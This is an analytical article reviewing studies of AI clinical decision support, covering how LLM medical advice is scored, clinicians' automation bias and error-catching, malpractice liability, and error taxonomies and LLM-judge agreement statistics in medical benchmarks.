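Omissions are so prominent partly because of how the responses were scored. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict automated grader often counted an action as missing if the response only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told. ClinTraj has a similar limitation, since its systems had to answer in a compact format and a doctor could fill some of the gaps. Whether doctors do so depends on how carefully they check the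 advice.

NOHARM's physicians agreed far more often than ClinTraj's raters. When they considered an action clearly appropriate or inappropriate, their ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. This figure includes chance agreement and leaves out actions of uncertain value. The physicians also had an easier task, because they rated one named action at a time, while ClinTraj's raters had to notice that something was missing and decide whether it was already due.

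The comparison also suggests that an LLM judge is better suited to matching responses to actions physicians have already rated than to rating harm itself. NOHARM's grader only had to do the matching, and its agreement with physicians (kappa) was 0.80. ClinTraj's judge had a disease guide but still had to decide how harmful each decision was for the individual patient, and its kappa was 0.21. The two studies calculated kappa somewhat differently, but the gap is large. Where physicians can rate the likely actions in advance, a hospital could use the judge only for matching.

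### Correcting an error partway through

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when someone objects to an unsafe or unacceptable decision. They took the first such decision the judge found in a trajectory, kept everything up to that point the same, and reran the next two checkpoints with different feedback. Human raters then assessed 150 of these errors without knowing which feedback the system had received.

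| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next checkpoint | New potential harm within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Told only that the decision was not accepted, and to reconsider | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Told what was wrong, what to do instead and why | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting the AI's advice without explanation worked no better than saying nothing. This matters for software that only lets a clinician accept or reject advice. A rejection may protect the patient from that recommendation, but it gives the system no information about what to change. Explained corrections worked about equally well as a structured form (73.6%) and as ordinary prose (72.6%), so clinicians wouldn't need to learn a special format.

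The explained correction also led to more new problems. Only 39.6% of errors ended in a safe recovery, meaning the system fixed the error, its next decision was at least defensible, and no new potential harm followed. In another 21.4%, the system fixed the error and then made a new potentially unsafe decision.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a system may keep following a correction after new results have made it out of date. Suppose a reviewer tells the system to start a blood thinner because a heart attack looks likely. If the next day's scan shows a tear in the aorta, the drug could be dangerous. Claims that the latest evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after an explained correction and 13% after a bare rejection. Multiplying these shares by the rates in the table gives about 6% and 3% of all the errors tested. Outdated corrections could therefore explain only about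 a third of the extra harm.

The researchers counted only new problems unrelated to the original error, which may explain some of the rest. A system that still recommends sending an unstable patient home may recommend nothing else that could count as a new problem. Once corrected, it has to choose tests and drugs, and any of those choices could be a mistake.

The corrections were also imperfect. A language model wrote them from the judge's description of the error, and the human raters considered 72% of them clinically valid. The reference standard confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 cases, so some corrections may have pushed the system away from a reasonable decision. Among those 84, the explained correction still resolved the error more often than a bare rejection, by 54 percentage points, but it also led to new harm more often, by 11 points. Anyone who corrects an AI system during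 a stay should therefore reread its next recommendations in full, not just check that the original error has gone.

### The missing comparison with doctors

Chen and colleagues hid the real doctors' decisions from the AI systems and never had those decisions rated, so we can't tell whether an unsafe share of 55.2% is better or worse than ordinary care. The doctors who treated these patients may also have delayed a test or accepted a risky treatment, and ClinTraj's scale would count those decisions as unsafe too.

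The researchers could use the hospital records to compare the AI's decisions with the doctors'. They could put both in the same format and give them to raters who don't know which is which. The comparison wouldn't be perfectly fair, because the doctors could examine their patients and a chart doesn't record everything they considered. But it would show how much of the potential harm is specific to AI.

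Other studies have rated doctors and AI on the same scale, though not over a hospital stay. Wu and colleagues had 101 general physicians write plans for the NOHARM cases. The physicians scored higher with AI assistance than without it, but still lower than the leading models alone. The strict grader may have penalised physicians for not writing down steps they would have taken.

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues compared AI and physician recommendations from real online urgent-care visits in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (2025). When the two disagreed, raters more often preferred the AI's recommendation. The AI seemed better at spotting critical warning signs and following guidelines, while the physicians were better at adapting to information that emerged during the visit. The physicians could see the AI's recommendations, and nobody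 knows whether they looked, so the two sets of recommendations may not be independent.

A hospital stay also requires adapting to new information. In ClinTraj's hospital cases, the share of potentially unsafe decisions rose from 23% at admission to 29% at the last checkpoint before discharge. An AI system that outperforms doctors in a single consultation may therefore lose some of that advantage over several days. Testing this would require a study that rates both throughout the same admissions.

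## How often clinicians catch errors when they review AI advice

ClinTraj rated AI advice as if no clinician reviewed it before it reached the patient. In practice, a clinician decides what to do with the advice and may reject the worst of it. How much harm this prevents depends on how often clinicians notice mistakes and act on them. One obstacle is automation bias, first described in aviation research, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

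### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Much of the evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe independently. In 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its record system. Pressing it sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, which returned advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 of these consultations. For each one, Kenyan physicians compared the original notes, the advice and the final notes.

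They found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to adopt it fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) reached the final notes. Follow-up reviews found that no patient came to harm as a result. The advice also corrected some of the clinicians' own mistakes. The reviewers had found a safety concern in 547 of the original notes, and the advice led clinicians to remove the risk fully in 67 of these and partly in 51. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, but its results give this breakdown.)

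The researchers infer that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on helpful advice (22%, or 118 of 547). That comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. The researchers re-examined the cases flagged as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Such an error reaches the final notes if the clinician does nothing, whereas helpful advice takes effect only if the clinician edits the notes. Clinicians made no changes in response to the advice in 62% of consultations, so inaction alone would produce some of the gap. The count of harmful advice is also uncertain, since most records had only one physician reviewer and one reviewer flagged 10 of the 37 major concerns.

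In 362 consultations, clinicians kept a risky plan even though the model had given them helpful guidance. Mistrust may partly explain this. In a parallel study, Penda's clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't fit local conditions. For example, GPT-4o flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude.

A later version of AI Consult ran automatically and used a green, yellow or red signal to show how serious a problem it had found in the clinician's notes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, studied a nearly identical tool across about 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The team included staff from Penda and from OpenAI, which makes the model. This is compatible with the earlier result,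 because a tool can reduce errors overall even if clinicians accept some of its bad advice.

The effect on patients is less clear. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

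The trial also suggests that ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 918 as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of these involved neutral or unsafe alerts, so at least 634 were responses to advice the panel had rated safe and appropriate. Some of those clinicians may have had a good reason that they didn't write down.

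### Experiments with wrong advice

A review of clinic records can't show what a clinician would have done without the wrong advice, so researchers also run experiments in which they control the errors.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

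| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave only partial protection. The 30% error rate was high, but the initial run of correct suggestions resembles hospital use, where clinicians have less reason to check a tool with a good record.

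Training in the use of AI may not be enough protection either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group's advice contained no errors, while the other's had serious errors planted in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those three cases was about 23 points. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

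Both experiments exaggerate automation bias because they compare wrong advice with correct advice. A physician who spots a planted error and ignores the advice still lacks the help that correct advice would have given. Some physicians would have made the same mistake without AI advice, because a case that misleads a model may also mislead a person.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), an AI system listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses, which only some of the physicians could see. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who could not see it. At the 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened without the suggestion, so it may have caused about eight. The difference between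 the groups was not statistically significant, so those eight could also be due to chance.

Hospital logs have the same ambiguity. If a log shows that the AI and the clinician both chose pneumonia, an investigator can't tell whether the clinician adopted the advice or had already reached that diagnosis. Recording the clinician's provisional diagnosis before the advice appears would help distinguish the two cases.

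### Errors that clinicians overlook

Some kinds of error are much easier to notice than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department in which an open model drafted discharge documents for 58 patients. Doctors edited 48 of the drafts before signing them.

| Error in the draft | Errors found | Corrected by doctors |
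|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 |

A doctor who has just examined a child is likely to notice an invented symptom. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it appears where the reader expects a medical term and usually fits the sentence. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. GPT-4o made similar mistakes in Kenya, where it expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition".

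Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies left in the trial's final records as seriously consequential. But the doctors missed 20 of the 44 errors even though they edited 83% of the drafts, so frequent editing doesn't mean that doctors are catching the mistakes. Software could highlight each expanded abbreviation next to the original letters so that doctors know where to look.

Light editing is equally hard to interpret. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a pilot covering 100 hospital admissions. Residents (doctors in training) changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior physicians then found more errors in the AI drafts. Measuring only edits would therefore have made the AI drafts look better.

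### Whether seeing the reasoning helps

Keeping a complete record of an AI system's reasoning may not help clinicians catch its mistakes. To test whether reading the reasoning helps, researchers need to give two groups of clinicians the same advice and show the reasoning to only one group, but few trials do this.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often clinicians catch errors in AI advice. In the study, 101 American radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the other three received GPT-4's output in different formats.

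| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong first diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

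(The ranges reflect whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support that, since both groups gave the model's wrong diagnosis about equally often. In the step-by-step group, every wrong diagnosis came with faulty reasoning, so the radiologists always had a flaw to find. They still gave the model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, though some may have reached it independently.

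The reasoning may instead have persuaded radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. Part of the gain may also have come from GPT-4's own accuracy, because it got one more case right when it wrote out its steps. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 could raise a group's score by up to five points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step format still performed best. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, its advantage was no longer significant. They point out that this comparison drops the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

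The most surprising result was that doctors shown a list of five diagnoses followed wrong first diagnoses most often, even though doctors are taught to consider alternatives to protect against premature closure. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was lower on the list. Each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and the cases with wrong diagnoses differed between formats, so one or two convincing wrong diagnoses could have made a large difference.

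Earlier research on medical images also gives mixed results. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on cases of acute breathing failure. Some received predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding a heat map of the image areas that had influenced the model recovered only about two of those points, and that gain could have been due to chance.

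*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a more encouraging study by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. The tasks may explain the difference. When a heat map marks a supposed lesion, a radiologist can check that spot on the X-ray. A heat map for breathing failure shows which areas influenced the model's output, but a clinician may not be able to tell whether they were good evidence for pneumonia.

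If that explanation is right, reasoning helps most when it directs the clinician to something outside the model, such as the scan, a laboratory result or a linked guideline, because a fluent argument alone offers less to check. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians' performance depended more consistently on whether the AI was correct, and on their prior attitude to AI, than on whether it gave an explanation. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

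A clearer test for language models would use real errors that a model had made. One group of clinicians would see only the model's diagnosis, a second would see the same diagnosis and the model's reasoning, and a third would see both, with each finding in the reasoning linked to the chart. A fourth group would work without AI, to measure how many clinicians make the same mistake on their own.

### Designs meant to improve checking

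Other trials have changed how clinicians and AI systems work together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2026) had the clinician and the AI assess each case separately. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. In one version the clinician saw the AI's opinion first, and in the other the clinician gave theirs first. The 70 clinicians scored 85% in the first version and 82% in the second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two versions was not significant.

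This trial doesn't isolate the effect of showing reasons, because the comparison group received no AI advice. It also provides little evidence about how often clinicians catch errors. The AI scored 90% alone, so clinicians could improve just by agreeing with it more often. Testing whether a workflow improves checking requires cases where the AI is wrong.

Clinicians who commit to an opinion before seeing AI advice may still change it. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan before they saw the AI's feedback. The workers then changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. The feedback influenced them, but the changes weren't necessarily improvements. Because this design preserves the original plan, a reviewer can see whether the AI introduced an error or the clinician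 had already made it.

Another approach is to warn clinicians when the advice looks doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 physicians who had training in AI. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the advice for three of these contained planted errors. Some physicians also received a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a rating of the advice for each case. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families and was shown as a number and a traffic light. Physicians who received both the reminder and the ratings scored significantly higher than those who saw only the advice.

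This result is promising because it concerns cases with known errors. But the physicians received the reminder and the ratings together, so we can't tell from the trial which helped. The ratings may also work less well on natural errors, because the researchers inserted the trial's errors into ChatGPT's advice and other models may have found them easy to recognise. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may share it, given how often Bolla and colleagues found models agreeing on exam questions. If all three raters agree with a wrong diagnosis, the physician sees a green light and has even less reason to check.

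### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

Even a clinician who doubts the AI's advice may hesitate to reject it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock malpractice cases run by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, who first published the results in 2025. Members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both shares were lower when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

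According to Medicine@Brown (2025), the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case, including one with no AI. Participants who also learned the AI's error rates were less likely to find against the radiologist. This makes sense, because radiologists often have to disagree with a screening tool. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a bleed. If it detects 18 of the bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans, it raises 67 alarms, and 49 of them are false. A careful radiologist would reject nearly three-quarters of them. A jury that hears only about the one alarm the radiologist wrongly rejected may take the disagreement itself as a sign of carelessness.

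Participants judged short written cases on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Courts have also set few precedents on AI in radiology. But the fear of a lawsuit can affect care before any case reaches court. Bernstein expects more defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves. The same fear also pushes doctors to follow the AI's alarms over their own judgement, which could make false alarms more harmful to patients.

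Reading a scan twice may reduce a radiologist's malpractice risk. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once. However, many departments have little time to read every scan twice.

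The American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, which would give juries the error rates that made a difference in Bernstein's study. In the meantime, a hospital could ask clinicians to write a brief reason when they reject an important alert. The reason would show that the clinician had considered the alert and could give the AI system something to act on, which a bare rejection does not.

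## Sorting errors into recurring types

A clinician's note on why they rejected an alert describes one error. A hospital that collects a few hundred such notes can look for failure modes, the types of error that recur across cases and may share a remedy. The number of errors counted under each type depends heavily on how the types were defined, who sorted the errors and which cases they read, so two audits of the same model could easily differ on which problem is most common.

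### From case notes to a list of types

Reviewers usually build such a list in stages:

1. They read a sample of wrong answers and write a short, open note on each, such as "diagnosed pneumonia without asking for the scan".
2. They group notes that describe the same problem and name each group.
3. They define each type and state what it excludes. Premature closure might require that the model gave a final diagnosis without requesting a decisive test that was available. A model that requested the test and misread it would belong elsewhere.
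4. Two or more people apply the definitions to new cases without seeing each other's labels.
5. They measure how often they agree, rewrite the definitions that caused disputes, and try again.
6. They count each type and report the denominator, meaning the number of cases in which it could have occurred.

In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) tested six models. Each model received a brief description of a patient, asked questions, gave a provisional diagnosis, ordered tests and then gave a final diagnosis. The researchers read some of the exchanges and named the common types of failure, and a language model then sorted cases into those types. It classified 348 cases as poor hypotheses, 291 as premature closure, 90 as inadequate investigations and nine as errors in diagnostic coding.

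Those counts total 738, but the paper gives the number of classified cases only as "X". If all six models attempted all 990 physician-reviewed cases, their published accuracy implies about 4,450 wrong final diagnoses, six times as many as the classifier sorted. Classifying a different selection of errors could have changed the ranking. The main analysis also reports no comparison between the classifier's labels and human labels. The counts suggest which failures to look for, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how often a model settles on a diagnosis too early.

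### Cognitive errors, stages of work and faults in knowledge

Researchers have sorted errors by at least three principles. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from the psychology of human diagnosis. Its benchmark, OncoRounds, takes a model through 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case has three rounds, from an outpatient visit to detailed genetic results, and the model can request one piece of information at a time. An LLM judge reviewed 1,008 reasoning traces from 17 models and found errors in 89 (8.8%), assigning 93 labels in total. The most common types were search satisficing (ending the search after finding one plausible explanation), premature closure and anchoring.

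The 8.8% error rate covers only traces in which the judge recognised a bias or a flaw such as a contradiction. The researchers excluded incomplete workups, missed key findings and incorrect diagnoses from the labels because the benchmark measured those separately. This exclusion is the main reason the rate looks low for a benchmark whose 32 models got the final-round diagnosis fully right only 41.6% of the time.

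*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) sorted failures by stage of work. The researchers gave AI agents 100 tasks adapted from real specialist consultations, which required searching a patient's record, deciding what to do, placing orders and writing a note. They checked the work at 670 checkpoints and categorized each failure by the type of checkpoint, without having to guess what the model was doing. On average across 12 models, clinical reasoning accounted for 50.4% of failed checkpoints, placing orders for 18.8%, documentation for 18.4% and data retrieval for 12.4%.

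These percentages are shares of failures, not the chance of failing at each stage. If half of all checkpoints test reasoning, reasoning would account for half the failures even if every stage were equally hard. Shares can also mislead when comparing models. Documentation made up 28.1% of GPT-5.5's failures and 13.4% of Grok-4.20's, and the researchers suggest that stronger models attempt fuller notes and so leave out more of what the notes should contain. But if a weak model fails 100 checkpoints, 13 of them in documentation, and a strong one fails 40, 11 of them in documentation, the strong model's share is about twice as high even though it made fewer documentation errors.

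In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined six models' answers to questions from online medical communities, looking for faults in each model's knowledge or its use of the case in its 100 lowest-scoring answers. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a physician's advice and described the cause of the error, and the researchers clustered these descriptions into seven types. Neglect of the patient's circumstances accounted for 35% to 48% of errors, depending on the model, and overly rigid use of guidelines for 22% to 32%. Knowledge gaps never exceeded 17%. For two of the models, the percentages add up to 123 and 133, so some of their answers apparently received more than one label. Rescaling these percentages to total 100 for each model narrows the range for neglected circumstances to between 35% and 43%. The types of error in a model's 100 worst answers may also differ from those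 in its everyday mistakes.

An invented case shows how the three approaches differ. A patient has swollen legs and a low potassium result, and the model recommends a diuretic that lowers potassium further.

| Basis of the taxonomy | Possible label | What the coder has to establish | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive errors | Anchoring on the swollen legs | Whether an early impression made the model discount the potassium result | Ask the model to reconsider its first impression |
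| Stages of work | Retrieval if the model never opened the result, reasoning if it did | Which parts of the record the model opened | Repair the search, or check each drug against recent results |
| Faults in knowledge or context | Neglect of the patient's details, or ignorance of the drug's effect | Whether the model knows that the drug lowers potassium | Highlight abnormal results, or supply a drug reference |

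A hospital would probably do best to start by sorting errors by stage of work, because it can often identify the stage from a log. Knowing the stage can also lead directly to a fix. When Liu and colleagues looked more closely at two of the models tested on PhysicianBench, they found that most failures in placing orders came from agents that wrote the right action in the note but never created the order. Software could catch this error by comparing the note with the orders.

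Sorting errors by stage also has a weakness, because one early mistake can cause several later failures. In the same two models, most documentation failures resulted from earlier errors. Counting only the earliest failure in each task would better show where repairs are needed.

Cognitive labels are harder to apply consistently because they overlap. A model that stops after finding one plausible diagnosis has usually also accepted it without enough verification, so it fits both search satisficing and premature closure. Braitsch and colleagues' summary shows the difficulty. In their methods, they class search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring as cognitive biases. In their results, they report that those three were the most common errors and that process errors outnumbered cognitive biases, which can't both be true under the paper's definitions.

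### Whether a model can be "anchored"

Braitsch and colleagues argue that language models fail in the same ways as novice clinicians. The outputs do look alike, but calling an error "anchoring" suggests that an early impression kept the model from giving later evidence enough weight. A reader of the trace often can't tell whether that happened.

In one OncoRounds case, a 70-year-old man has a new dark nodule on his ankle and takes drugs to prevent infections. Three models settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with weakened immunity, although a relapse of his earlier blood cancer was more likely. The judge labeled this error anchoring for one model, premature closure for another and availability bias (overweighting diagnoses that come easily to mind) for the third, yet its comments describe all three as anchoring on Kaposi sarcoma. The three traces differ in detail, but counting the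 same mistake under three types makes a shared problem harder to see.

A trace may also point to a different cause than the label given to the error. In another case, a model kept diagnosing a lymphoma-like complication of transplants when the patient had a rare blood cancer. The judge labeled this high-severity anchoring. But the trace includes the benchmark's "partially correct" mark for the model's previous diagnosis, followed by the inference that the model should keep that diagnosis. If the trace is faithful, the scoring feedback misled the model, and the same error might not occur in a hospital without such feedback.

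Sometimes a model never obtains the evidence that should have changed its conclusion, which is a different error from discounting evidence it has seen. On average, models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and only 26% in the last. One model wrote that it needed to request a test for certain gene rearrangements, then assumed the result was negative without requesting the test and recommended standard chemotherapy. The patient had the rearrangements and needed more intensive treatment.

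Braitsch and colleagues also find anchoring in how diagnoses changed between the first and last rounds. Of the 323 attempts that began with a wrong or incomplete diagnosis, 34% ended with a correct one, compared with 49% of the 307 that began correctly. Early errors could explain that gap, but so could some cases being harder and some models weaker in every round. The required answer also became much more specific. In one case, "acute leukemia" with a recurrent lung clot was enough in the first round, but the last round required the leukemia subtype, that it was a relapse, the clot and heart failure. Eighteen of the 19 models that started correctly on this case lost full credit by the end, though many of them may have given much the same diagnosis as before.

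Changing the conditions a model works under gives better evidence of what causes its errors than labelling its output. Chiu and colleagues also tested their models with the full case given at the outset, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 69% of cases instead of 35%. Missing information therefore seems to explain about half of its errors, although the model may have recognised some of the published case reports once it saw them whole. Yan and colleagues gave models retrieved medical references for recent cases. Qwen3-14B, a small model, improved from 8.7% to 15.5%, while GPT-5.2 improved only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Lack of knowledge appears to matter much more for the small model.

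A similar test could detect anchoring. Researchers would give a model the same complete evidence twice, once with its own earlier wrong diagnosis in the prompt and once without. If the model repeated the mistake much more often when the prompt included the earlier diagnosis, that diagnosis would be a cause of the error. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that long prompts and long exchanges might also explain the decline across rounds, so the two prompts should be equally long. Until someone runs such a test, "anchoring" is best read as a description of the output.

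### Scoring how well the reasoning is written

Some researchers also score the quality of the reasoning, because counting errors doesn't reward good reasoning. Braitsch and colleagues used R-IDEA, a rubric that medical educators developed to assess trainees' admission notes. It gives up to four points for a summary that pulls the case together, and up to two each for the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the discussion of the alternatives. A total of at least six out of ten counts as high quality.

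The traces averaged 8.22, and 91.1% scored at least six. Among the 17 models, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.56), but there were large exceptions.

| Model | Mean R-IDEA score | Overall accuracy | Traces with a labelled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 | 9.40 | 58.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.23 | 68.1% | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.93 | 59.0% | 18.3% |
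| MiniMax M2.1 | 7.82 | 66.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.45 | 50.0% | 25.0% |

MiniMax M2.1 ranked second for accuracy among all 32 models, and GLM 5 ranked fourteenth. A model can get a high rubric score by writing a clear argument from too little information, since the rubric measures the quality of the written argument. The share of available information that a model requested predicted its accuracy better than the rubric score did (correlation 0.69).

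*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* reports that human raters using R-IDEA on trainees' notes agreed well, with a reliability coefficient of 0.84, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for the original IDEA tool. R-IDEA's reliability on model outputs is still unknown. In a study by Ismail and colleagues that the review describes, physicians weighted rubric items by importance. Models met 80% to 90% of the low-stakes items but only 32% to 42% of those essential to safety, a gap that equal weighting would hide.

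### Language models as coders

The 17 models in OncoRounds wrote about three million words of traces, which would take a person around 200 hours to read. An LLM judge can read them much faster. The researcher gives it the definitions, the case and a trace, and it returns a label, a severity and an explanation.

The judge may apply the definitions badly, so someone has to compare its labels with those of other coders. The simplest measure is the percentage of traces on which two coders agree. When errors are rare, this percentage can be high even if the coders seldom mark the same errors, because they agree on the many traces that neither of them marks.

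| | Coder B: error | Coder B: no error |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: error | 40 | 50 |
| Coder A: no error | 50 | 860 |

They agree on 900 traces, or 90%. But each coder marked 9% of the traces, so they would often have agreed that a trace was sound even if they had placed their marks at random. Cohen's kappa, which Chen and colleagues used to check ClinTraj's judge, corrects for this. The chance that both coders mark an error is 0.09 × 0.09, and the chance that neither does is 0.91 × 0.91, so they would agree on about 83.6% of traces by chance:

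κ = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39

The low value reflects a real problem, because when one coder marks an error, the other agrees only 44% of the time.

Some researchers think kappa understates agreement when one label dominates. Yan and colleagues instead used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, to measure agreement between two physicians. The physicians had reviewed a random sample of 50 cases and approved nearly all of them. On the invented labels above, AC1 would be 0.88. That may be a fair summary for confirming that most traces are sound, but an auditor studying the errors needs to know that the coders rarely found the same ones. Publishing the full table lets readers judge the agreement for themselves.

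Agreement figures are hard to compare between studies. OpenMedEval reports 87% agreement with human reviewers, while an audit of medical examinations in Spain found a kappa of only 0.43 between two judges on the type of failure. These figures are on different scales because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. With two labels, 87% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.74 if both coders use the labels equally often, but only 0.43 if both use the more common label for 87% of cases. Naming the type of failure is also harder than deciding whether an answer is wrong, because several types may fit.

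*A rubric landscape* cites an audit of 21 LLM judges in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. The audit also found that a judge can give consistent answers when rerun and still be strongly influenced by the order of the options, so rerunning the same judge is a poor substitute for a second coder.

The evidence for OncoRounds' error labels is thin. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the reasoning errors, and the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 of its assessments. If 8.8% of traces contain errors, such a sample would include only four or five of them, too few to test eight types of label. The researchers also report a kappa of 0.80 (weighted to penalise large disagreements more), but this measures agreement between a haematologist and a different judge, GPT-5 Mini, on diagnoses and treatment plans. One published example of confirmation bias has a dash instead of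 an explanation.

Claude Opus 4.6 also assessed its own traces and found errors in 3.3% of them, compared with 10% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It therefore did not favour every model from its developer, but in the Kaposi sarcoma case it rated its own error as medium severity and the other two as high. A judge from a different developer could show whether that difference in ratings reflects a bias.

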